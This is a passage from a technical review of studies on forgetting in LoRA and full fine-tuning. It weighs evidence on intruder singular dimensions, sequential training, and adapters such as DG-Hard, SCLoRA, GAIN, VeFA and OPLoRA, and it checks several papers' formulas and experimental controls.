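They also tested the obvious alternative of halving the whole update by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Halving recovered 76% of the losses and kept 56% of the gains and 97.5% of the task score, which makes it a strong baseline. The intruder experiments lack this kind of whole-update comparison. If halving a LoRA update worked nearly as well, it would beat most of the intruder edits.

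The detailed scores for Qwen3.5-4B after training on Winogrande help locate the damage. "Size" is how large the remaining update is relative to the original update.

| Model | Size | Winogrande | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0 | 63.9 | 93.0 | 86.4 | 50.6 | 60.4 |
| Fully fine-tuned | 1 | 89.7 | 57.1 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 75.2 |
| Update halved | 0.50 | 85.7 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 60.9 | 72.6 |
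| DG-Hard | 0.31 | 89.4 | 87.7 | 73.9 | 85.0 | 75.7 |
| DG-Hard, adjusted | 0.50 | 89.3 | 90.3 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 79.8 |

Abro and Tahir conclude that the damage is concentrated in the weak directions. The GSM8K results fit this, since the strong directions alone cause only about 15% of the original loss. On ARC-Challenge, however, the strong directions cause more than half of the loss, although they make up only a tenth of the update's squared size. At equal size, DG-Hard repairs the damaged scores no better than halving the update does. It preserves the gains better, scoring 87.1 on HellaSwag against 60.9 for halving. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where full fine-tuning stores what it has learned than about which directions cause forgetting.

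A second comparison at roughly equal size, on Llama after medical training, adds little. Abro and Tahir count only the GSM8K score as damaged there, and it had fallen by 1.6 points, less than the 3-point drop they require elsewhere.

Some of the recovered ability may never have been lost. After medical training, Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 93.0% to 1.1%, and DG-Hard brought it back to 81.6% without showing the model any mathematics. This recovery suggests that the model had stopped working through problems or giving answers in the expected format. DG-Hard also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests to 84.0%, after training on Winogrande had lowered it from 88.0% to 75.5%. The safety tests didn't include the models with halved updates, so shrinking the update might have had the same effect.

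### Does forgetting sit in different parts of the spectrum?

Nobody has applied the same edit to both kinds of model, so the two results don't show that LoRA's forgetting is concentrated in a few strong directions while full fine-tuning's is spread over many weak ones. Neither edit transfers to the other kind of model. A rank-16 update to a 4096 × 4096 matrix has at least 4,080 singular values of zero, so the median and DG-Hard's cutoff are both zero, and the method discards nothing. A fully fine-tuned model usually has no leading intruder to shrink. The studies also measured forgetting differently, one by pretraining loss and the other by benchmark scores.

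*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) divides the singular vectors of each matrix into dominant, intermediate and trailing groups for several adapter methods. It then restores the pretrained vectors in one group and keeps the fine-tuned vectors in the others. With the largest adapters, restoring the dominant group reduced forgetting the most for every method, even MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest pretrained directions and mainly changes the trailing group. The effect on task performance followed no consistent pattern. Because the edit uses the pretrained singular values throughout, it tests the effect of rotating the leading vectors but not of increasing an intruder's singular value. Still, the results suggest that changes at the top of the spectrum cause a disproportionate share of forgetting.

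The output layer behaves differently. Han and colleagues split the change in each output row into a part along the leading direction that the rows share and a remainder. Removing the shared part left forgetting almost unchanged, at 0.98 to 1.10 times its earlier level, but undid between 8% and 134% of what the model had learned (above 100%, it did worse on the new text than before training). Removing the remainder undid less than 2% of the learning and raised forgetting to 1.6 to 2.4 times its earlier level.

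In that layer, then, the strong direction was responsible for the learning and the weaker ones limited forgetting, which fits neither the intruder explanation nor the noise explanation. The result also makes the intruder experiments more convincing, because it shows that undoing part of an update can make forgetting worse. Shrinking intruders was therefore not guaranteed to reduce forgetting.

### What a large singular value indicates

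Researchers often treat the singular value of a direction as a measure of its importance. But the contribution of one direction to the output for an input $x$ is

$$\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

so it also depends on how much of the input lies along $v_i$. A direction with a singular value of 10 contributes 0.1 if the input's component along it is 0.01. A direction with a singular value of 1 contributes 0.5 if that component is 0.5. What the later layers do with $u_i$ matters as well.

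In pretrained matrices, the dominant singular directions are a fairly good guide to which directions matter. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* finds that they overlap strongly with the directions to which the loss is most sensitive. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) found exceptions by comparing the input singular vectors of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the main directions of the data flowing through each layer. In many attention matrices, only the vectors with the largest singular values lined up with the data. In several feed-forward matrices, those with the smallest values did too, while those in the middle looked random. Removing the small singular values did little harm before fine-tuning on a task but significantly degraded performance afterward.

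LoRA updates give even less reason to equate size with importance. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, took trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and changed the singular values of the update while keeping its directions. For each direction they computed

$$g_k = u_k^\top G\, v_k$$

where $G$ is the gradient of the loss on 128 examples. This is the rate at which the loss changes as the singular value grows. In the most aggressive version, they weakened directions with a positive $g_k$ and strengthened those with a negative one, holding the sum of the singular values fixed. For Llama, this meant adjusting only 1,024 numbers.

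Tian and colleagues strengthened some directions in trained adapters and weakened others, without adding new directions or training further. This raised Llama's score on a set of common-sense questions from 74.0% to 78.4%. Its adapter already contained useful directions, but their strengths were wrong. The same procedure cut Qwen's score on an instruction-following test from 59.0% to 17.3%, and it improved only three of the eight combinations of model and task. When they chose the directions at random as a control, no score changed by more than 0.7 points.

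The random control is relevant to the intruder experiments, even though Tian and colleagues measured task scores and not pretraining loss. If moderate random changes to an adapter's singular values barely affect its task scores, then the small drop in task performance from shrinking an intruder to 0.7 isn't specific to intruders. Many directions may have larger singular values than the task requires.

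An intruder can therefore rank among the top ten singular vectors of a matrix without the task needing it to be nearly that large. A pretrained direction becomes dominant through training on a huge and varied corpus, whereas an intruder can become dominant in a thousand steps on one narrow dataset, and how high it ranks depends heavily on the learning rate. The task can still need the direction itself, since the MNLI model at rank 1 lost almost a fifth of its accuracy without it. But on QQP at rank 8, the last 30% of the intruders' size contributed nothing measurable to accuracy and accounted for a third of the forgetting.

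## Sequential training and generalization to new data

Shrinking an intruder dimension can restore some of what a model learned in pretraining. This doesn't establish whether intruder dimensions also make a model perform worse on tasks from earlier rounds of fine-tuning, or on unfamiliar examples of its current task. Researchers use "generalization" to describe performance in all three cases.

### Three meanings of generalization

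Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort customer emails and later fine-tunes it again to spot fraudulent invoices. The company can then test whether the model still predicts ordinary text as well as it did after pretraining, whether it can still sort emails, and whether it spots fraud in invoices from a supplier absent from its training data. A model that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on the others.

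Shuttleworth and colleagues write that models with fewer intruders generalize better, by which they mean that those models keep more of their pretraining ability. Wang and colleagues define robustness as the change in a model's score on other datasets after fine-tuning on one. This also measures what the model has kept, not how it handles new examples of the task it has just learned.

On new examples, Shuttleworth's team measured only ordinary task accuracy, which did not correlate significantly with the number of intruder dimensions. The correlations were −0.34 for RoBERTa and −0.32 for LLaMA2-7B, so accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower in models with more intruder dimensions.

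### Six tasks in a row

Shuttleworth and colleagues tested how well a model retains earlier tasks by training RoBERTa-base on MNLI, QQP, SST-2, SIQA, WinoGrande and FEVER, in that order. After each task they merged the LoRA update into the weights and started a fresh adapter. At every stage they tested the model on all six tasks. For each task they trained a new classification head, the small final layer that turns the model's internal state into a label.

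A model might fail an earlier task with its old head only because its internal states have shifted and the head no longer fits them. Training a new head tests whether those states still contain the information the task requires. It can also hide some forgetting, because the new head relearns part of the task from the training data.

LoRA and full fine-tuning were equally accurate after MNLI. As training continued, LoRA lost accuracy on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks lost the most. Each task added intruder dimensions to the LoRA weights, while the fully fine-tuned weights stayed close to the pretrained structure. Shuttleworth's team concluded that the accumulated intruder dimensions caused the faster forgetting, and they recommend keeping a separate adapter for each task instead of merging them.

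This seems to reverse the single-task result, in which LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning. The accumulation of intruder dimensions could explain the reversal, but the single-task experiment measured loss on pretraining text, while the sequential experiment measured accuracy on earlier tasks. LoRA might be better at retaining pretraining ability and worse at retaining performance on fine-tuned tasks, even before intruder dimensions accumulate.

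The experiment used one small model and one order of tasks. As in the single-task runs, the learning rate rose as the rank fell, so the low-rank models that forgot most also had the highest learning rates. In a repeat of the sequence with $\alpha$ fixed at 8, the high-rank models forgot earlier tasks much more than they had before, and they also had intruder dimensions. A high rank alone therefore doesn't prevent forgetting. But the learning rate was probably higher in these runs too, so they don't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the intruder dimensions.

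Shuttleworth's team didn't shrink any intruders in the sequential training experiment, and doing so wouldn't necessarily help. An intruder from the SIQA training might well damage performance on MNLI, but one from the MNLI training may be part of how the model solves MNLI, so shrinking it could make the model worse at that task. It would be useful to shrink the intruders from each task separately and measure the effect on all the other tasks.

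### A sequence in which LoRA forgot almost nothing

Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, reports what looks like the opposite result. Pandey trained models in sequence on RTE, MRPC, CoLA and SST-2, four tasks from the GLUE collection of language-understanding tests. In BERT-base, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA at rank 8. In RoBERTa-base, the drops were 24.2 and 1.7 points.

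LoRA probably forgot little because it hadn't learned much from each task. Pandey used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, which is ordinary for full fine-tuning, but Shuttleworth's team used a rate 7.5 times as high for LoRA at the same rank. Pandey also put adapters on only two attention matrices in each layer. BERT's final average accuracy with LoRA was 59.5%. Adding back the accuracy lost to forgetting gives an average of about 60% immediately after each task, compared with 79% for full fine-tuning. A model that always gives the most common answer would also average about 60% across these four validation sets.

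Results from a longer sequence support the same conclusion. After Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA's accuracy on MRPC, the paraphrase test, fell by 36 to 38 percentage points. About 68% of the MRPC validation pairs are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering "paraphrase" to never answering it would show a similar drop, from about 68% to about 32%. The LoRA model may therefore never have learned to recognize paraphrases.

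Pandey attributes LoRA's low forgetting to its frozen weights, not to its low rank, based on experiments that fine-tuned BERT with different parts frozen. Forgetting was 13.2% when only the last of the 12 layers was trained, 5.2% when that layer's attention weights were also frozen, and 3.1% when all 12 layers were frozen. Freezing surely limits forgetting, but it also limits learning, so the same objection applies.

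The two sequential experiments therefore don't really conflict. LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster when its learning rate was high enough to match full fine-tuning on MNLI, and it hardly learned those tasks when the rate was low enough to prevent forgetting. A fair comparison would match the two methods on accuracy immediately after training on each task, then measure how much accuracy each one later loses.

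### The angle between tasks

*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Steele, 2026) proposes that forgetting depends mainly on how the tasks relate to one another and hardly at all on the adapter's rank. The gradients from training on a task span a subspace. The minimum principal angle $\theta$ between two such subspaces is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. For example, the floor and a wall of a room have a minimum principal angle of 0 because they share the line where they meet.

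With $F$ for the forgetting of an earlier task and $a$ and $b$ for constants, Steele's bound is

$$F \le a\,(1-\cos^2\theta) + b$$

The bound rests on four assumptions:

- Each task's gradient subspace stays the same during training.
- Tasks interfere mainly with the tasks next to them in the sequence.
- The loss is smooth.
- The effective rank of the updates levels off at large angles, whatever the adapter's nominal rank.

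Steele observed the last of these in experiments but didn't derive it. In rank-16 adapters, the gradients had an effective rank of only about 1.3.

The derivation starts from the change in an earlier task's loss $\ell$ when training on a new task moves the weights by $\Delta$. If the loss is smooth, with curvature at most $L$, then approximately

$$F \le \|\nabla \ell\|\,\|\Delta\|\cos\theta + \tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

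The first term is largest when the subspaces share a direction and is zero when they are perpendicular. This agrees with older methods that protect earlier tasks by keeping new updates perpendicular to them. But the last step replaces $\cos\theta$ with $1-\cos^2\theta$, which is zero at 0 degrees and largest at 90, and this replacement doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

Steele acknowledges that the direction of the effect comes from fitting data, so the formula is an empirical fit, not a theorem. Steele also suggests that more diverse tasks may be easier to forget. On synthetic tasks built from gradient matrices with chosen angles, the fit gave $a = 1.93$ and $b = -0.07$, although the theorem requires $b$ to be at least zero. The fitted formula predicts forgetting of 0.41 at 30 degrees, 1.38 at 60 and 1.86 at 90, with the most forgetting when tasks are perpendicular.

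The synthetic data matched the formula closely, with a correlation of 0.994. Forgetting hardly changed between ranks 1 and 32, with a standard deviation of 0.8% of the mean. Real tasks deviated much more. Steele trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, and RoBERTa-base on five GLUE tasks.

| Rank | Forgetting, CIFAR-100 | Forgetting, GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6% | 8.8% |
| 8 | 13.5% | 11.1% |
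| 16 | 12.7% | 10.8% |

The standard deviation of forgetting across ranks is 18.5% of the mean for CIFAR-100 and 9.9% for GLUE. Steele calls this approximate independence of rank, which is generous for CIFAR-100, where forgetting was more than 50% higher at rank 8 than at rank 4. Three ranks are also too few to establish independence. Because $\alpha$ stayed at 16, the multiplier $\alpha/r$ fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose, which may have offset an effect of rank.

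The angle itself was a worse predictor of forgetting. Across pairs of CIFAR-100 tasks, its correlation with forgetting was −0.51, whereas the formula predicts a positive correlation. Steele attributes this to differences in task difficulty and found a positive correlation in six of seven layers when analysing them separately. Both results are uncertain because they rest on only eight to ten pairs of tasks.

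Steele also uses the angle to explain why Biderman and colleagues found more forgetting at higher ranks. Steele proposes that rank affects forgetting when tasks are similar, but not when the angle exceeds about 38 degrees. But the angles in both benchmarks were 45 degrees or more, so neither benchmark tests the claim about similar tasks.

The table still helps interpret the six-task sequence. Steele kept the learning rate fixed within each benchmark and found the least forgetting at the lowest rank. Shuttleworth's team raised the learning rate as the rank fell and found the most forgetting at the lowest ranks. This suggests that their result was due more to the learning rate than to low rank, although Steele didn't test ranks 1 and 2 on real tasks.

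Steele measured gradients, not the singular vectors of the weights, so the experiments don't show whether intruders were present. The angle could still affect intruders. For example, suppose two tasks each add a direction of strength 0.8 to the Gaussian matrix with a critical strength of 1. Both directions stay below the threshold if they are perpendicular, but if they coincide, they add up to 1.6 and create an intruder. Similar tasks could therefore cross the threshold together, while dissimilar tasks would each need an update strong enough to cross it alone. Nobody has measured both angles and intruders in the same sequence of tasks.

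### Intruders and the gap between training and test loss

Cadenhead and colleagues more directly compared intruder counts with performance on new examples. They measured generalization as test loss minus training loss. A large gap suggests that a model has fitted peculiarities of its training data.

In RoBERTa-base, full fine-tuning left few intruder dimensions but had the largest gap. The two methods with the smallest gaps, Asymmetric LoRA and its chained version, also had relatively few intruders. In ViT-Base, full fine-tuning left many intruders, and its gap was the smallest of any method on CIFAR-10 but relatively large on the other image dataset. Chaining adapters added intruders but did not reliably widen the gap.

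So the intruder count doesn't predict the gap, at least across methods. But the gap is a poor guide to quality. A model with a training loss of 0.80 and a test loss of 0.90 has a smaller gap than a model with losses of 0.10 and 0.40, but its predictions are much worse. On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning had both the smallest gap and the lowest test accuracy. Cadenhead's team counted intruders at the end of training but measured the gap at the epoch with the lowest validation loss, so the two numbers may come from different checkpoints.

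### Simple features and familiar features

Two models with the same test accuracy can rely on different features of the data, so they may behave differently on new data. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) reports that full fine-tuning favours simple features, whatever the task, while LoRA favours features that were already common in the pretraining data.

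For example, suppose every positive review in a training set happens to contain the product code ZX41. Looking for the code is a simple rule that fits the training data perfectly. Judging tone is more complicated, but a pretrained model already represents tone well. If the reported biases apply here, full fine-tuning would tend to rely on the code and LoRA on the tone, so LoRA would do better on reviews of other products. If the task were instead to sort messages by an unfamiliar code, LoRA's preference would be a disadvantage.

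A preference for familiar features can be compatible with the finding that LoRA adds unfamiliar singular vectors, because each direction of an update has separate input and output vectors. If the input vector picks up a familiar feature and the output vector is new, the update makes more use of an old feature and can still create an intruder among the output vectors. The preference would also fit Xie and Alanwar's evidence that LoRA's directions align with strong pretrained directions more than random ones do. This connection is tentative because the reported explanation concerns features, not singular vectors.

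### Examples on which people disagree

LoRA and full fine-tuning also treat ambiguous training examples differently. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, used sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. It measured disagreement by the entropy of the labels, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. Pairs with an entropy below 0.4 counted as clean, such as a 90–10 split (0.33), and pairs at 0.7 or more counted as contested, such as a 60–30–10 split (0.90).

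Steele added these pairs to 20,000 ordinary training examples and tracked the loss on each pair, taking the majority label as correct. The table gives the average change in loss during training for RoBERTa-base on pairs from SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI.

| Method | Contested pairs | Clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, r = 4 | +0.17 | −0.59 |
| LoRA, r = 16 | +0.16 | −0.68 |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.75 | −1.05 |

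If a model starts by giving each label a probability of one third, a 0.17 rise in loss lowers the correct label's probability to about 28%, and a 0.75 fall raises it to about 71%. Steele calls the rise "un-learning", and it occurred with LoRA in all six models tested. Steele also fully fine-tuned four of the models, which lowered their loss on contested pairs.

Steele attributes un-learning to low rank, arguing that a small adapter can't fit clean and contested pairs at once. Unreliable majority labels don't seem to be the cause, because training on the full distribution of people's answers produced almost the same rise (0.18). But the rise was larger at rank 16 than at rank 4 in eight of the nine comparisons, whereas a higher rank should reduce it if low rank were the cause.

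A simpler possible explanation is that the learning rate was too low for LoRA. Steele used 0.00002 for every method, as Pandey did, and LoRA again learned less. RoBERTa's average validation accuracy was 56% with LoRA at rank 4, 62% at rank 16 and 68% with full fine-tuning. Models tend to learn clear patterns before they fit individual exceptions, so the LoRA runs may have stopped after learning the patterns but before fitting the exceptions. Repeating the runs at LoRA's best learning rate would test this.

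The tracked pairs were also in the training set. Full fine-tuning may have lowered their loss by memorizing the majority labels, which wouldn't help with unseen contested pairs. The experiment therefore measures what each method fits during training and gives little evidence about generalization to new examples.

Steele didn't measure weight spectra, so a link between un-learning and intruders has not been demonstrated. The low learning rate makes a link unlikely. Shuttleworth's team found few or no intruders in RoBERTa at rank 64 with the same multiplier of 2 and almost the same learning rate. Smaller adapters start with even smaller steps. If Steele's adapters also have no intruders, something else must have caused the rise in loss.

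## Adapters designed to forget less, as tests of the explanation

Several groups have designed adapters to reduce forgetting, and each design can be used to test whether intruder dimensions cause it. If they do, a method that prevents them should preserve more of the pretrained model's abilities than one that leaves them in place. But most of these methods also make the update smaller, which tends to reduce forgetting with or without intruder dimensions.

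### Limiting the strength of an adapter

Xie and Alanwar turned their threshold into a training rule. They lowered each layer's $\alpha$ so that the final strength of its update's leading direction would be at most 0.7 times the layer's critical strength. The final strength isn't known before training, so they estimated it from an earlier run. The rule never raises a layer's $\alpha$.

The table gives their results for Mistral-7B at rank 256. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 62.6% on HellaSwag. The accuracy ranges for the cap cover the variants they tried.

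| Training | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity | Task perplexity | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 4.71 | 1.427 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Cap at 0.7 | 1.77 | 1.333 | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 1.318 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The cap removed 62% of the added perplexity without hurting task performance. But lowering $\alpha$ by the same factor in every layer, to the same average strength, did about as well. The layer-by-layer cap had a 16% advantage in perplexity, but the accuracy scores didn't confirm it. The total amount of weakening therefore matters much more than how it is distributed across layers.

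A uniform reduction also moves layers below their thresholds, so this control doesn't count against the intruder explanation. The thresholds within one adapter lie close together, so the two versions should remove many of the same intruders. The control separates the effect of the choice of layers from that of the update's overall size, but it can't show whether forgetting depends on the intruders or on that size.

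The cap may also have left many intruders in place. Across 19 Mistral adapters, Xie and Alanwar found that half the matrices had an intruder once the leading direction reached 0.61 times the theoretical threshold. The cap is higher, at 0.7 times the threshold, so if the rule worked as intended, more than half of the matrices at the cap would still have had an intruder, compared with 91% of all matrices under the usual recipe. Counting the intruders in the capped adapter would show whether forgetting fell further than the number of intruders did.

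Converting perplexity to loss gives a rough test of whether crossing the threshold does extra damage. From a base perplexity of 4.9, Mistral's loss rose by about 0.67 with the usual recipe, 0.31 with the cap and 0.21 at half the learning rate. Halving the rate made the leading direction 2.3 times weaker. If forgetting grows with the square of the update and the whole update shrank in proportion, the rise in loss should have been 5.3 times smaller. It was only 3.3 times smaller, so the smaller update alone could explain the improvement.

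In Qwen2.5-7B, where few matrices had intruders to begin with, the cap had almost no effect (perplexity rose by 0.34 against 0.35). When Xie and Alanwar instead strengthened the weaker layers towards their thresholds, the rise nearly tripled, to 0.99. Both explanations predict this, because strengthening those layers made the update larger and brought more layers close to the point where intruders form.

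### Clipping every direction

Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, limit the update's singular values during training. Their method, SCLoRA, writes the update as $U\Sigma V^\top$, trains all three parts, and clips each value in $\Sigma$ to between zero and a chosen quantile of the singular values of $W_0$. A penalty keeps the columns of $U$ and $V$ nearly perpendicular, so the values in $\Sigma$ stay close to the update's true singular values.

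Whether this prevents intruders depends on the quantile. In the square Gaussian matrix from the threshold theory, the singular values run from 0 to 2, and about 61% of them lie below the critical strength of 1. Clipping at the median would limit every direction to a strength of 0.81, too weak to create a new leading vector, but clipping at the 90th percentile would allow 1.6, which is easily enough. Real layers have different spectra, so one would have to compare the quantile with each layer's threshold.

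Wi and Park report that SCLoRA forgot less than LoRA and did better on the new tasks. They explain this with a theorem that treats pretraining as a prior belief about the weights. Near the pretrained weights, the log probability of that prior falls by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta-\theta_0) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\min}(F)\sum_i \sigma_i^2$$

where $\theta-\theta_0$ is the update flattened into a vector, $F$ is the Fisher information matrix (a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight), and the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the update. Their printed version has the square root of the sum and no factor of one half, which can't hold for small updates. If $F$ is the identity and the update has size 1, the log probability falls by 0.5, but the printed formula requires a fall of at least 1.

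Even the corrected bound does not depend on whether an update creates intruders. It is the same for one direction of strength 2 as for sixteen directions of strength 0.5, because the squared strengths sum to 4 in both cases, but in the Gaussian matrix only the single strong direction would create an intruder. The bound also guarantees almost nothing when the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ is close to zero, which is likely in a large network because many changes to the weights barely affect the predictions.

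### Staying within the span of the pretrained matrix

GAIN restricts the kind of change an adapter can make. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, freeze the pretrained weights and learn one scaling factor for each number that enters the attention output matrix. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also scales the numbers entering the last matrix of the feed-forward block. VeFA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, has the same form. In each case, the new matrix is

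$$W = W_0 S$$

where $S$ is diagonal and starts as the identity.

The main proposition behind GAIN is that $W_0S$ has the same column space as $W_0$ if all the factors are positive, because each column of $W_0S$ is then a positive multiple of the matching column of $W_0$. Yao and colleagues conclude that GAIN can't produce outputs in new directions while LoRA can, and that this difference determines whether a model forgets.

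The proposition is true, but it doesn't distinguish GAIN from LoRA. Two independent columns in the plane already span the plane, so no change to the matrix can take its outputs outside that span. The same holds for any square matrix of full rank, which should include the 1280 × 1280 attention output matrices of GPT-2 Large, since pretrained matrices normally have full rank. It also holds for the 1280 × 5120 feed-forward matrices, because their columns span all 1280 output dimensions. LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore also stay within the span of both matrices that GAIN-FFN changes.

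Yao and colleagues also state that scaling leaves the singular vectors unchanged, which is false in general. For example, the matrix with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3) has output singular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Halving its second column gives rows (6, 4) and (−4, 1.5) and turns the leading output singular vector by 23 degrees.

A fixed span doesn't rule out intruders, because scaling alone can create one. If one multiplies a single column of the square Gaussian matrix by $s$, the result of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché applies with $\ell = s^2$, so a new leading vector appears once $s$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. For a Gaussian matrix with the shape of GPT-2 Large's feed-forward matrix, the threshold is 1.73. GAIN-FFN's largest factor reached 1.78 in one run. With VeFA, one factor in RoBERTa-base changed by 3.9, from 1 to either 4.9 or −2.9. Pretrained matrices aren't Gaussian and many factors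 change at once, so these numbers don't prove that either method produced intruders.

### What GAIN's results support

The experimental results are more persuasive than the proposition. Yao and colleagues trained five models, with 774 million to 70 billion parameters, on eight text domains one after another. At the end, GAIN-FFN's perplexity on the earlier domains was 7% to 13% lower than the pretrained model's, while LoRA's was 18% to 36% higher.

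The baseline is the pretrained model, so results on a domain can improve overall even if the model forgot some of what it learned from that domain. In GPT-2 Large, GAIN-FFN lowered perplexity on each domain by an average of 17.9% just after training on it, but perplexity on the earlier domains was only 12.9% below the baseline at the end. Some of the improvement also came from training on other domains. Yao and colleagues trained separate models on five domains and found that 20% to 40% of the variation in the models' scaling factors was common to all five. Keeping only this common part preserved 81% of the benefit to other domains.

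The comparison across models also used a learning rate of 0.001 for both methods, which was too high for LoRA on several of the models. When Yao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on medical abstracts alone, LoRA raised perplexity on the abstracts by 5.4% at that rate but lowered it by 3.7% at a rate of 0.0003. The results for GPT-2 Large allow a fairer comparison. Negative numbers are improvements over the pretrained model.

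| Method | Domain just learned | Earlier domains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN-FFN, learning rate 0.001 | −17.3% | −13.4% |
| GAIN-FFN, learning rate 0.01 | −22.5% | +13.5% |
| LoRA, r = 1, learning rate 0.0003 | −17.6% | +7.2% |
| LoRA, r = 8, learning rate 0.001 | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| LoRA, r = 8, with a penalty on changing important weights | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| LoRA, r = 8, with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |

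These runs used two different domain orders, but the order changed GAIN-FFN's results by less than a percentage point. When GAIN-FFN and LoRA learned each new domain about equally well, GAIN-FFN ended about 20 points better on the earlier ones. This is good evidence that scaling existing features can adapt a model with little forgetting.

Keeping updates inside the span can't be the reason GAIN-FFN forgets less. At the highest learning rate, its updates were still inside the span, but performance on the earlier domains fell below its level before training. Replay, which mixes a few old examples into each new domain, doesn't restrict the span, yet LoRA with replay retained as much as GAIN-FFN and learned more.

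Update size is a more likely explanation. After training on all eight domains, Yao and colleagues compared the ten leading singular directions of five attention output matrices with those of the original matrices. The overlap, where 1 means that the two subspaces coincide, was 0.91 for GAIN-FFN and 0.53 for LoRA at rank 8. But LoRA's updates were also 2.4 times as large (24% of the size of $W_0$, against 10% for GAIN-FFN), and smaller updates would both turn the leading directions less and cause less forgetting. Yao and colleagues also treat the missing 0.47 as intruders, but the overlap also falls when an original direction, which is not an intruder, moves up from fifteenth place into the top ten.

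VeFA's results agree with GAIN's. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of seven image datasets, with 16 examples per class, and tested it on the other six. Accuracy on the other datasets fell by an average of 4.5 points with LoRA and hardly changed with VeFA. Nearly half of LoRA's total drop in accuracy came from training on satellite images. VeFA also scored slightly higher than LoRA on the datasets it was trained on (89.5% against 88.3%), so weaker learning doesn't explain why it forgot less.

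Wang and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, in which the pretraining loss rises by

$$\mathrm{Tr}(\Delta\,\Sigma_x\,\Delta^\top)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the update and $\Sigma_x$ describes how the pretraining inputs vary. They split this into a part inside the subspace of leading pretrained outputs and a part outside it, and attribute the outside part to intruders. But both parts follow the same formula. If an update adds 0.5 to the output for some input, the squared error rises by 0.25 whether the change is inside the subspace or outside it. The analysis explains why a small update does little harm, but not why an intruder would do more harm than an equally large change inside the subspace.

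They also projected trained LoRA updates onto the pretrained subspace, which often restored some performance on other tasks. Projection also shrinks the update, so this test needs the same control as Shuttleworth and colleagues' edits to intruder dimensions.

### Protecting the leading pretrained directions

Another group of methods keeps the adapter away from the strongest directions of $W_0$. In *MiLoRA* (2024), the adapter starts from the weakest pretrained directions, but training can still move it into the strong ones.

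Xiong and Xie (2025), in *OPLoRA*, enforce the separation throughout training. If $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the $k$ leading output and input vectors of $W_0$, their update is

$$\Delta W = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,BA\,(I - V_kV_k^\top)$$

The factor on the right makes the update send each protected input vector $v_i$ to zero, so the new matrix still sends $v_i$ to $\sigma_i u_i$. The factor on the left does the same for $u_i$ in the transpose, so the new matrix's transpose still sends $u_i$ to $\sigma_i v_i$. Therefore $u_i$, $\sigma_i$ and $v_i$ remain an exact singular triple of the new matrix. Projecting only the outputs wouldn't guarantee this, because the update could still send $v_i$ to an unprotected direction.

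Xiong and Xie tested $k = 16$ and $k = 128$ on LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and reported less forgetting than with LoRA at competitive task scores. Their method is a better test than most of whether an update's direction affects forgetting, because it needn't shrink the update much. In a 4096 × 4096 matrix, protecting 128 directions on each side removes about 6% of the squared size of a randomly oriented update. If trained LoRA updates aren't much more aligned with the protected directions than a random update is, a large reduction in forgetting can't come mainly from making the update smaller. But all the methods shared the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others.

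OPLoRA doesn't prevent intruder dimensions. For example, it can protect the leading direction of a 9 × 9 diagonal matrix with entries from 1.0 to 0.2. An update of strength 10, spread equally over the other eight axes, satisfies the constraint but creates a new leading vector with a singular value of about 10.6. This vector's highest cosine similarity to any original singular vector is 0.37, so it counts as an intruder at a cutoff of 0.5. The protected vector is unchanged but now ranks second.

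This creates a conflict over the source of the harm. Xiong and Xie attribute it to the part of the update that overlaps the leading pretrained directions. Koubbi and colleagues found such an overlap in trained adapters and also attribute forgetting to it. But when Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates aligned with the top pretrained directions, no intruders appeared at any strength, so if those updates cause forgetting, they do so without intruders.

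Both explanations can hold, because an update can change a matrix harmfully without producing an intruder. Suppose the matrix's leading singular value is 10, well above the rest, and an update sends the same input direction to a perpendicular output direction with strength 10. The leading output vector turns by 45 degrees, so every text that activates this input direction now produces a substantially different output. But the vector's cosine with the original is still 0.71, far above the cutoff. An adapter with 16 directions could turn an old leading vector in this way and also add a new one.

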